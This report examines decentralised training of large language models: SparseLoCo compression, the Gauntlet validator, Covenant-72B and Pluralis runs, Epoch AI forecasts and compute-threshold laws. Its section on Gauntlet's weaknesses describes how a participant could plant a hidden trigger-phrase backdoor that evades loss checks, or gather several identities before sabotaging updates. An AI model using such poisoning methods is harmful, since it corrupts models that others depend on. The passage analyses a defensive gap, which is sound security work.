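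4. Every replica averages the messages and makes the same update: θ (new) = θ − η × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a chunk has only four values and the replica sends one of them without rounding. In the first round the values are 0.50, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05, so it sends 0.50 and saves the others. In the second round the new pseudo-gradient is 0.10, 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05. Adding 95 per cent of the saved values gives 0.10, 0.485, −0.195 and about 0.10, so the replica sends 0.485. This includes 95 per cent of the second parameter's first-round change, sent one round late.

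The compression ratio follows from the size of a chunk. At 32 bits per value, 4,096 values take up 131,072 bits. SparseLoCo sends 64 values at 2 bits each, and each also needs a 12-bit label for its position in the chunk, because 2¹² = 4,096:

compression = (4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) = 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

The labels therefore take up six times as much space as the values. In theory about 7.4 bits per label would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that the more complex encoding took too much work. Each participant's whole message is about 2 gigabytes per round, compared with 291 gigabytes for the full pseudo-gradient at 32 bits. It is also about 37 times smaller than it would be with INTELLECT-1's earlier method, which reduced values to 8 bits.

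### What the compression costs

Google's experiments gave little reason to expect this to work, since discarding values and rounding them to 2 bits had each made models much worse. Sarfi and colleagues also got poor results when they simply added sparsification to DiLoCo. They suspect the outer optimiser's momentum was the cause, because it keeps repeating the few large changes that sparsification keeps.

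SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, but its buffer has much the same effect because it is also a running total of past changes. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a model with 512 million parameters. Removing momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. Giving each replica its own running total brought the loss back to 2.76, even when they deleted the largest quarter of the total's values after every round. The buffer also preserves what the rounding loses, which probably explains why 2-bit values did no measurable harm here, although training failed with 1-bit values.

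The next table shows the final loss of the 512-million-parameter model with 16 replicas. Data parallelism reached 2.69.

| Method | Values sent | Synchronising every 15 steps | Every 50 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | All | 2.77 | 2.87 | 2.94 |
| SparseLoCo | 1.56% | 2.76 | 2.92 | 3.06 |
| SparseLoCo | 12.5% | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |

The longer the replicas train alone, the more values they need to send. Covenant AI sent 1.56 per cent of the values (64 out of 4,096) every 30 steps. When sending that share, SparseLoCo was slightly better than DiLoCo at 15 steps and clearly worse at 50. Covenant AI may therefore have given up some quality for its very small messages. The largest model in the controlled tests had 2 billion parameters, about a thirty-seventh as many as Covenant-72B. Sarfi and colleagues say it wasn't practical to train the 72-billion-parameter model a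 second time in one data centre for comparison.

### Time spent computing

Each round allowed 20 minutes for computing, and the exchange took another 70 seconds on average. The processors were therefore busy for about 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for INTELLECT-1 when its nodes were on three continents. INTELLECT-1 synchronised less often, every 100 steps. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report published during the run, gives a similar figure, with 6 per cent of the time lost to communication.

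The connection speeds in the technical report are harder to believe. Lidin and colleagues say that the 70 seconds assumes at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. But at those speeds, uploading a 2-gigabyte message would take 145 seconds and downloading 19 other participants' messages would take ten minutes, so the processors would be busy only about 60 per cent of the time. The figures roughly agree if the speeds were meant to be in megabytes per second, a unit eight times as large. A participant would then have needed a download speed of about 4 Gbps, far beyond an ordinary home connection.

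### How Gauntlet judges a contribution

Covenant AI screened strangers' pseudo-gradients with Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, as described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Gauntlet tests whether a contribution makes the model better, whereas TOPLOC, the method that protected INTELLECT-2, tests whether a contributor ran the right model. Under Gauntlet, participants are free to change their software or train on extra data if that helps.

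1. Each participant is given its own portion of the training data for the round, though portions can overlap.
2. Participants upload their pseudo-gradients before a deadline. The validator checks that each one arrived on time, has the right format, and comes from an up-to-date copy of the model.
3. For a random selection of participants, the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the contribution: loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − b × Δ). The step size, b, is smaller than in real training because a single contribution is noisy.
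4. The validator measures the loss score on text assigned to that participant and on other text. It records +1 if the assigned text improved more and −1 if it improved less, and keeps a running average, μ.
5. It ranks the selected participants by their loss scores on the other text and updates a long-term rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games.
6. It multiplies the rating by μ. The participants with the highest results, up to a maximum of 20 for Covenant-72B, contribute to the update.
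7. The system scales their pseudo-gradients relative to the median size, then averages them.

Suppose a contribution lowers the loss on unassigned text from 2.500 to 2.497, a loss score of 0.003, and scores 0.004 on the participant's own text. The validator records +1 because the second score is higher. If the participant had copied someone else's work, neither score would be consistently higher. The +1s and −1s would roughly cancel out, leaving μ near zero, so the copier's final score would also be near zero, however good the copied pseudo-gradient was.

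The long-term rating is necessary because loss scores vary a lot from one round to the next, even for a participant whose behaviour hasn't changed. Comparisons within a round are more reliable. In a simulation, a participant that trained on twice as much data consistently received a higher rating.

Each check deals with a different problem:

| Bad contribution | Main check |
|---|---|
| Late, missing or in the wrong format | Quick checks |
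| Calculated from an old copy of the model | Quick checks and long-term rating |
| Useless or harmful to the model | Loss before and after |
| Copied, or submitted under several identities | Assigned against unassigned text |
| Good in one round but poor in most | Long-term rating |
| Far too large | Scaling to the median |

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, failing a quick check multiplied μ by 0.75, so three failures in a row reduced it by more than half. The validator also used the scores to set payments. It subtracted the lowest score from each one and squared the result, which was meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many weak identities. For example, a participant 10 points above the lowest score would get 100 shares, while ten participants each 1 point above it would get 10 shares between them.

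### What Gauntlet could miss

The validator can't run the full test on every participant in every round, and in the smaller run it tested five at a time. A participant could therefore build up a good rating and then send something harmful before its next test. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and say that a single enormous pseudo-gradient could disrupt training if it got through.

The smaller run scaled every contribution to the same size and used only the sign of each value in the final update, so no parameter could move by more than a fixed amount. The equations for Covenant-72B include the scaling but not the sign step. Scaling should prevent the attack that Blanchard and colleagues described, in which one participant forces a plain average to any value it chooses. With 20 contributors, an attacker would control about a twentieth of the average. Someone who held several of the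 20 places would control more, and could get those places by doing useful work under several identities before attacking.

A subtler attacker could train the model properly on the assigned text while also teaching it a hidden response to a rare phrase. The phrase would hardly ever appear in the validator's batches, so the loss on ordinary text would fall as expected and Gauntlet would probably reward the participant. Gauntlet's tolerance of extra training data is useful for encouraging better work, but it also makes this attack easier.

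Neither technical report describes an experiment with a deliberate attacker. The published simulations cover a participant that processed more data and one that fell three rounds behind. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted work each round and the system used an average of 16.9 submissions, but Lidin and colleagues don't break down the reasons for the rejections. Some of the rejected submissions may have been dishonest, some poor, and some over the limit of 20. The finished model is good evidence that Gauntlet could handle the people who took part. Most of them were there to earn tokens, though, and a saboteur who didn't care about payment would be a harder test.

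### The benchmark results

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B and five other models. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
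| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so Consilience did no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1 did only a little better. Covenant-72B is clearly the strongest of the three models trained over the internet, but it is also by far the largest, so the gap between it and INTELLECT-1 is little evidence of how well SparseLoCo or Gauntlet works.

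The models trained in data centres are closer to Covenant-72B in size, but they still differ from it in training text, tokenisers and methods. In the last phase of training, Covenant AI used about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This was just over 1 per cent of the total, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before that phase, Covenant-72B was behind both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on this test, so its lead came from a choice of text that a developer with a single data centre could have made just as easily.

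Covenant-72B came close to LLaMA-2-70B after training on a little over half as much text. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and developers have since become much better at choosing training text. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". The results show that a permissionless network can produce a respectable large model, but they don't measure how much quality, if any, was lost by training over the internet.

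Covenant AI also trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens of example conversations, without using the network. This version followed instructions better than K2's chat version, scoring 64.7 against 45.5 on the IFEval test, but did worse on school mathematics problems, scoring 63.9 against 79.0 on GSM8K.

### Twenty participants or seventy

Descriptions of the run disagree about how many people took part. Clark puts the number at about 20, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says more than 70. The two figures count different things:

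| What is being counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Most contributions the system would use in a round | 20 |
| Average contributions used in a round | 16.9 |
| Average participants submitting work in a round | 24.4 |
| Different identities that contributed at some point | At least 70 |

Lidin and colleagues consider 70 the minimum number of participants, because an identity on the network can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the true number could be lower. Nobody has published a count of the people or companies involved.

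Each participant needed far more computing power than a home computer provides. Covenant AI required at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs or the equivalent, because each participant had to train a full replica of the model, though some supplied more. Participants did not need approval, but few people could afford the hardware. If everyone had supplied only the minimum, the average of 16.9 contributors would have used about 135 GPUs at a time, and each group of eight could have fitted in a single data-centre server.

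Most of these owners presumably took part for the money. They were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain founded in 2019 by Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor is divided into subnets, each devoted to a particular task, and Covenant AI ran its training on Subnet 3. The blockchain creates new tokens and distributes them among the subnets, where validators' scores determine each participant's share. These tokens give strangers a reason to lend expensive machines, but a fall in the token's price reduces their pay even if the quality of their work hasn't changed.

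### What stayed in a few hands

Each participant stored its pseudo-gradients with the cloud company Cloudflare instead of sending them directly to the others, and posted the details needed to read them on the blockchain. The others then downloaded the files the validator had selected. This avoids having to connect computers behind firewalls and gives every file a reliable time stamp. Lidin and colleagues admit that it also makes the system depend on the cloud provider. They used a common storage format, so a future run could probably move to another company, but a sudden loss of service would still interrupt the training.

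The validator had even more influence, because it chose whose work entered the model. Bittensor lets several validators score participants and combines their scores to set payments. Validators must deposit tokens, called a stake, which they can lose if they behave dishonestly. But for the training itself, Lidin and colleagues had the validator with the largest stake publish the list of selected participants and supply the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. They said that later versions could decentralise both jobs.

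Neither the technical report on Covenant-72B nor *Checkpoint-One* names the operator of this validator. Covenant AI says the role belongs to the largest validator "or the most trustworthy one", but doesn't explain who would judge that. The company also reports that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which caused participants to lose synchronisation, and that it made improvements to keep the validator running. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Covenant AI either operated the validator or worked closely with whoever did.

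Covenant AI managed the training, wrote the standard software and chose the data. It extended the learning-rate schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and lowered η from 1 to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end. It also shortened the time allowed for each round when participants found ways to work faster. Participants could have refused these changes, but their copies of the model would then have drifted from the validator's, and they would have lost their pay. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, the run had a good deal of operational centralisation even though anyone could join.

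### Who controls the network since April 2026

On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of secretly controlling a network that Steeves claimed to have given up, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people manage the shared account that approves upgrades to Bittensor, and Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled all three. He also said that Steeves had cut off the supply of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets and sold tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's own token fell by 15 per cent within two hours of the announcement.

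The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day and denied having any power to cut off new tokens. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because they weren't running, and that his sales had affected their supply of new tokens just as anyone else's would. He said the sales amounted to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting messages in a discussion channel.

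Even if Steeves is right, a wealthy holder without special privileges can reduce a subnet's income by selling the subnet's tokens. Steeves did not respond to the more serious claim about the three people who approve upgrades, and the available evidence doesn't settle it. The blockchain was less open than the training run. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a German-language guide written after the model was finished, says that Bittensor relies on "proof of authority", in which approved operators maintain the ledger, and that the Opentensor Foundation controls this process. Steeves gave the foundation as his affiliation when he co-wrote the first Gauntlet paper.

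Steeves relaunched Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic within days of the split, but Dare still held the key that gives formal control of the subnet, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. TAO Daily is a Bittensor community site that strongly favours Steeves, so its praise for the new project deserves caution, though the warning about Dare's key came from Steeves himself. The reports from April don't establish who has held the key since then, but they suggest that Steeves could persuade people to run his new software without owning the subnet.

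Steeves wants Teutonic to train a model with 1 trillion parameters, but in April it was working on one with about 1 billion. Participants compete to submit a complete model that beats the current best one on 10,000 samples of text, and the winner receives all the subnet's new tokens until someone else does better. Unlike Covenant-72B's participants, they don't average their work, so a single company could produce each winning version in its own data centre. If Teutonic ever reaches 1 trillion parameters, it may do so through many owners taking turns to train the model rather than pooling their computers.

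## Volunteers' own GPUs, and how much power open networks could gather

Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but each participant needed at least eight data-centre GPUs. Other projects try to use computers that people already have at home. The best-known success is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move to help in the search for new drugs. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 700,000 volunteers gave it a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which according to Epoch AI was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

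Folding@home can divide its research into independent tasks. A volunteer's computer downloads a task, works on it alone and sends back the answer. If the computer drops out, the project can give the task to another volunteer. Training a single model is harder because each update starts from the parameters the last one produced, so the computers have to keep exchanging results.

Some projects avoid the difficulty. MLC@Home asked volunteers to train many small, separate models (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021, *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*). *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, a post on Hugging Face, describes a relay in which one GPU at a time continues the run. A relay lets people share the cost of a model, but extra GPUs don't make training finish sooner.

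### A Bengali model trained by 40 people

Diskin and colleagues wanted volunteers to train one model at the same time. They recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other people to train sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali, which had few dedicated models.

The project used data parallelism, but each device worked at its own pace until the group had processed enough text for one batch. If a batch contained 4,000 examples, a fast GPU might process 3,000 of them while a slow one processed 1,000. The result was the same as ordinary training with large batches, and because the batches were large, the devices had to communicate less often.

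In earlier tests with several hundred volunteers, at least one had network trouble during most exchanges. The software can therefore average gradients in small groups. For example, it can arrange nine devices in a three-by-three grid. Each row averages its gradients, then each column averages the results, which gives all nine devices the overall average. A device that fails disrupts only its own group.

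The volunteers used 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 running at once, and the organisers added 16 rented GPUs. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s, a type of data-centre GPU. The model scored 92.0 per cent at sorting news articles, compared with 90.1 for XLM-R, which covers 100 languages and has 33 times as many parameters. XLM-R did slightly better at recognising names, with 96.5 against 95.5.

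SahajBERT was a real collaboration with a useful result, but it was an easy case in several ways. The model had only 17 million parameters, so a 60 Mbps home connection could send a full 32-bit gradient in about 9 seconds, compared with 89 minutes for a model with 10 billion. The organisers also admitted only people on an approved list. Some volunteers contributed through free cloud services, which the organisers had explained how to use, rather than from computers at home.

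### Splitting a model by layers

Training a large model takes more memory than a home GPU has. AdamW at 32-bit precision needs about 16 bytes per parameter: four each for the parameter, its gradient and the two running averages AdamW keeps. A model with 8.6 billion parameters would need about 138 gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24. In most decentralised projects each participant has to hold the whole model, which limits its size, according to a Fortune (2025) article about Pluralis Research, the startup where Long works.

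Pluralis instead divides the model by layers, a method called pipeline parallelism. Each node holds a group of consecutive layers, called a stage, and several nodes hold copies of the same stage. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a run with seven stages, which worked like this:

1. A program called a trainer, which holds no part of the model, sends a piece of text to a node in the first stage.
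2. The node runs its layers and returns the activations, lists of numbers that represent each token at that point in the model.
3. The trainer passes the activations to a node in the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the loss.
4. The trainer goes back through the same nodes in reverse order, telling each one how its output affected the loss. Each node calculates the gradient for its own layers.
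5. When the nodes in a stage have together processed 2,048 pieces of text, each updates its own copy of the stage.

Many trainers work at once to keep every stage busy. They send more text to faster nodes and skip any that have stopped responding.

Copies of the same stage drift apart, as replicas do in DiLoCo. Every 20 steps, the nodes in a stage average 5 per cent of their parameters, choosing a different 5 per cent each time, so each parameter is averaged once in 400 steps. The nodes keep training during the exchange, then correct their current values by the difference between the average and the value they started with. Suppose a node's parameter is 1.00 when an exchange begins and the group's average is 0.96. The correction is −0.04, so if the node has meanwhile reached 0.98, the new value is 0.94.

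### Why larger models suffer less from slow links

Pipeline parallelism has an advantage that the 2023 paper on SWARM, an earlier system of this kind, called the square-cube law. The name comes from geometry, where an object's volume grows faster than its surface. In a model, the amount of calculation grows faster than the amount of data passing between stages. Avraham and colleagues express this for a stage with L layers, where d is the number of values that represent each token, n is the number of tokens, and c is the compression ratio:

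calculation ∝ n × L × d²

data sent ∝ n × d / c

calculation / data sent ∝ L × d × c

Doubling d doubles the data each stage has to send but quadruples the calculation. On the same GPU, each stage then takes four times as long, so half the bandwidth is enough.

The advantage has limits. A larger model may need more stages to fit in the nodes' memory, and each extra stage adds a trip over the internet. New nodes also take longer to download a larger stage. When Pluralis ran the system in public, link delays and GPU type limited its speed more than bandwidth did, provided that nodes met the minimum.

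### Compressing what passes between stages

For a model that represents each token with 5,120 values, the activations for 4,096 tokens total 671 megabits at 32 bits per value. Sending them over a 200 Mbps link would take 3.4 seconds, and a transfer of this size happens in both directions at every boundary between stages.

Pluralis reduces this by making the values partly predictable. Suppose that three numbers represent each token and the third is always the sum of the first two. The sender can leave out the third number, because the receiver can work it out. Pluralis builds a similar rule into its model, so that about 51 numbers are enough to reconstruct all 5,120. In outline:

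sent = (X − P − T) × U

reconstructed X = sent × Uᵀ + P + T

X stands for the activations. P and T are values for each token's position and identity, which both nodes already have. U is a table with 5,120 rows and 51 columns that every stage shares, and Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The compressed message is about 6.7 megabits and takes 0.03 seconds to send.

Unlike sparsification and quantisation, this method loses no information, because the layers can only produce values that follow the rule. The restriction leaves the layers with fewer adjustable parameters, but Avraham and colleagues report that this did no harm in their tests on models with about 1 billion parameters.

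### From Node0 to Pluralis-13B

Pluralis first tried the approach in public with Node0, a volunteer run for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, reports that 303 participants used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs over more than three weeks. Many had connections slower than 100 Mbps. The loss stayed close to that of a comparison run done in one place, but the model was trained on only 36 billion tokens, about five per parameter, whereas Google's DiLoCo experiments used 20 per parameter. Exchanges between nodes also failed often, and nodes sometimes averaged with only a tenth of the others in their stage.

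The next run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or 532 billion according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, and the run continued while nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same theoretical computing power, it processed 63 per cent as many tokens per second as a group of H100 chips in one place. The final loss was slightly worse than in a centralised comparison.

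| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0 | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

Pluralis measured the FLOP for its 8-billion-parameter run. The other two figures are calculated with the same rule as Covenant-72B's. Pluralis describes the 13-billion-parameter run as a systems test. The nodes passed activations directly to one another, so they didn't need central trainers.

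Not every household could contribute to Pluralis-8B, because contributors needed a 200 Mbps connection, more than three times the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI gives, and a round-trip delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis also supplied much of the computing itself. An early copy of the run's dashboard, published by Pluralis, shows the company providing 92 per cent. The contributors' share may have grown later, but the company always ran the first and last stages alone and kept four of its own nodes in each of the other five. The run is good evidence that home GPUs can help train a model too big for any one of them, but weaker evidence that they could do so without relying on a company's machines.

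### Whether anyone holds the whole model

Avraham and colleagues say that under this system "no single party ever possesses the full weights", meaning the parameters. This is true of a contributor with one node, but not of Pluralis, which had nodes in all seven stages and saved copies of them in cloud storage. They also write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

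The claim matters because it could change who profits from a model. Each Covenant-72B participant had a full copy of the model, which they could keep and use without paying anyone. If each participant has only a piece, people who want to use the model must go through the network, which can charge them and share the income. Pluralis' *A Third Path* proposes giving the people who supply computing power part ownership of the model, so that they earn money alongside whoever proposed it. This might pay for training that is hard to fund when a model is open, because anyone can copy it.

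The arrangement would be difficult to maintain. A contributor with several nodes might receive several stages, and contributors could combine their pieces. Pluralis is working on a way to stop anyone from extracting a usable piece from a node. Backups are another problem. If every node with a particular stage left, the model would be useless without a saved copy, but anyone who stored copies of all the stages would have the whole model. Pluralis kept the backups for Pluralis-8B, so the run didn't test whether contributors could own a model collectively.

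Pluralis also controlled which nodes could join. A central program called the Authorizer tested each node's hardware and connection, checked that its software was unmodified, and assigned it to a stage. It issued short-lived credentials, so Pluralis could exclude a node by refusing to renew them. Only Pluralis's own nodes calculated the averages for each stage, because an unreliable contributor could have spoiled the exchange by leaving.

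These measures don't show that a node's calculations are correct. Snewin calls the software check used for Node0 a weak form of verification, and Pluralis' *Overview* lists defence against hostile participants as "not yet implemented". The average within a stage also gives more weight to nodes that report having processed more text, a weakness shared by Google's Decoupled DiLoCo.

### CrowdGPT and a Microsoft patent

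CrowdGPT, a much smaller project launched in 2026, has published a model for the public to train. Its model card, *Crowd-v1*, lists 657,787,392 parameters in one place and about 502 million in another. The smaller number is probably out of date, because the model's listed dimensions give exactly the larger one. At 16 bytes per parameter, training would take about 10.5 gigabytes of memory. Many gaming cards have that much, so CrowdGPT doesn't need to split the model.

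The published parameters are random, so the model can't write coherent text until people have trained it. CrowdGPT's licence lets anyone copy the model, the opposite of Pluralis's plan. The model card doesn't explain whether a central server combines participants' work, or how anyone checks that work. It reports no training results, so CrowdGPT is so far evidence only of interest in volunteer training.

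A single company can also direct training on home GPUs. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* describes a Microsoft patent for dividing training into small independent tasks and sending them to thousands of people's idle PCs. Owners would have to agree, and could earn credits or money. Microsoft has not announced a product.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated how quickly decentralised training could catch up with the frontier. It found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. The largest runs of any kind were growing about 5 times a year but were still about 1,000 times bigger. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year:

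years to catch up = log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, long enough to close a gap of about 2,000 times. Rounding may explain the difference. Consilience 40B took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule, and Grok 4 took roughly 1,700 times as much. Closing that gap would take 5.4 years. Either way, decentralised training would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

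The answer depends heavily on the decentralised growth rate, as the next table shows for a gap of 1,000 and frontier growth of 5 times a year.

| Growth of decentralised runs per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| 20 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 10 |
| 7 times | 21 |
| 5 times | Never |

Twentyfold annual growth is easier from a very small start, and recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier, which is growth of about 4.8 times a year, slightly below Epoch AI's figure for the frontier. Pluralis's two runs since then were much smaller.

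If the decentralised record had grown 20-fold a year from Consilience 40B's level in December 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October 2026, six times as much as Covenant-72B. If the frontier has meanwhile kept growing 5-fold a year, the gap is now about 3,600-fold. These few runs make it less likely that decentralised training will catch up by 2031, but they don't establish a new trend, and a single large run could change that assessment.

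### How much hardware a network could gather

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects could find enough hardware to keep growing at this rate. It used two earlier networks to estimate how large they might become:

| Comparison | Size of the network | Training run it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin | Equipment worth about $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

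The second row assumes that someone spent $30 billion on an AI data centre instead, which would buy a site of about 1 gigawatt. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years.

If training runs on open networks grew 20 times larger each year, they would be 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8 years. Because the frontier would also be growing, a 1,000-fold gap would shrink only to about 160-fold in the first case and 20-fold in the second. On these figures, open networks would run out of hardware well before they caught up. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that these networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, although cheaper and faster chips would raise these hardware limits.

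The comparison with Folding@home is generous in some ways. It assumes that a brief peak during a pandemic could last for 100 days, and that all the computing power could go into training one model. The early dashboard copy shows Pluralis-8B's processors running at about 20 per cent of their theoretical speed, half the figure Pluralis gives for a data centre. Training with many replicas also lowers a model's quality, and some of the computing power would be needed to make up for that. On the other hand, modern GPUs work much faster with the short numbers used in AI than with the longer ones used in many scientific calculations.

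Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy if a network pays them. But its specialised machines can't train a model, and like Folding@home's computers, they can work almost independently.

Epoch AI also considers all the world's AI chips, which are equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. Each of the largest data centres has the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Many chips may be idle at times, but Epoch AI thinks a decentralised project could obtain only a fraction of them.

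### The case for open networks

Supporters argue that Folding@home is a poor guide to how much computing power a network could gather if it paid contributors. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, accepts that volunteer computing peaked at about a hundredth of the capacity that Meta planned to buy in one year. But he points out that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power those Meta chips would need. Bitcoin mining looks smaller when measured by the value of its equipment, because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI estimates that all the mining equipment is worth only about as much as one site the size of Colossus 2.

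There are also large networks of ordinary GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad, a company that rents out people's computers, lists more than 60,000 active consumer GPUs a day. It also cites a preprint claiming that a blockchain called Pearl ran the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards. At the speed Snewin gives for that card, that many could perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, more than four times Folding@home's peak. According to the preprint, though, Pearl's GPUs did random calculations and no useful AI work. Payment can apparently attract a lot of hardware, but a network also has to ensure that the work it pays for is useful.

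The electricity would be affordable. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of running an RTX 4090 all month at $40 to $50, so running 60,000 of them would cost up to $3 million a month. That is very little compared with the cost of a large data centre, and the owners have already paid for the cards. But they would still expect some profit, and the project would have to pay for coordination and checking.

Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) goes further, claiming that the only question is when decentralised training will catch up. It cites Epoch AI's growth rates but omits Epoch's conclusion that decentralised training is unlikely to catch up this decade. It also says that Pluralis trained its 8-billion-parameter model on "thousands" of GPUs, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes.

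Fair Observer's better argument is that open networks don't need to match the frontier to be useful. Researchers in biology or mathematics may want a specialised model that takes much less computing. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines, as INTELLECT-2 showed. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* says that generating attempts often takes more than 90 per cent of the time in such training, and describes generating them on Macs while a data-centre GPU updates the model.

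Even by the smaller of Epoch AI's two comparisons, a network could train a substantial model. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be similar in size to those for GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model, and better training methods would now produce a more capable model with the same computing. A network could reach that scale and still be far behind the largest companies.

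## How laws based on computing power apply

A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would bring an open network under the European Union's strictest rules for AI models, which are based on FLOP regardless of where the computers are or who owns them. Other government rules are based on hardware. For just under 15 months, a United States executive order called on the owners of very large computing clusters to report them, but its definition of a cluster covered only machines in a single data centre.

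FLOP rules depend on how much arithmetic was used to train a model, while cluster rules depend on how much computing equipment someone has. Their effects are similar for a model trained in one building, but can differ greatly when a company links several sites or strangers pool their machines.

### Laws that count FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

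The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, although they don't bind the courts. "Cumulative" covers fine-tuning as well as the first stage of training. If a developer averages several sets of parameters, the computing used to produce all of them counts. For example, if eight DiLoCo replicas each use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold even though each replica is far below it.

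California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law defines a developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

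New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

None of these laws requires the machines to be in one place, so a company can't escape them by splitting a run across its own sites. It could, however, report a false total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that governments using compute thresholds have relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

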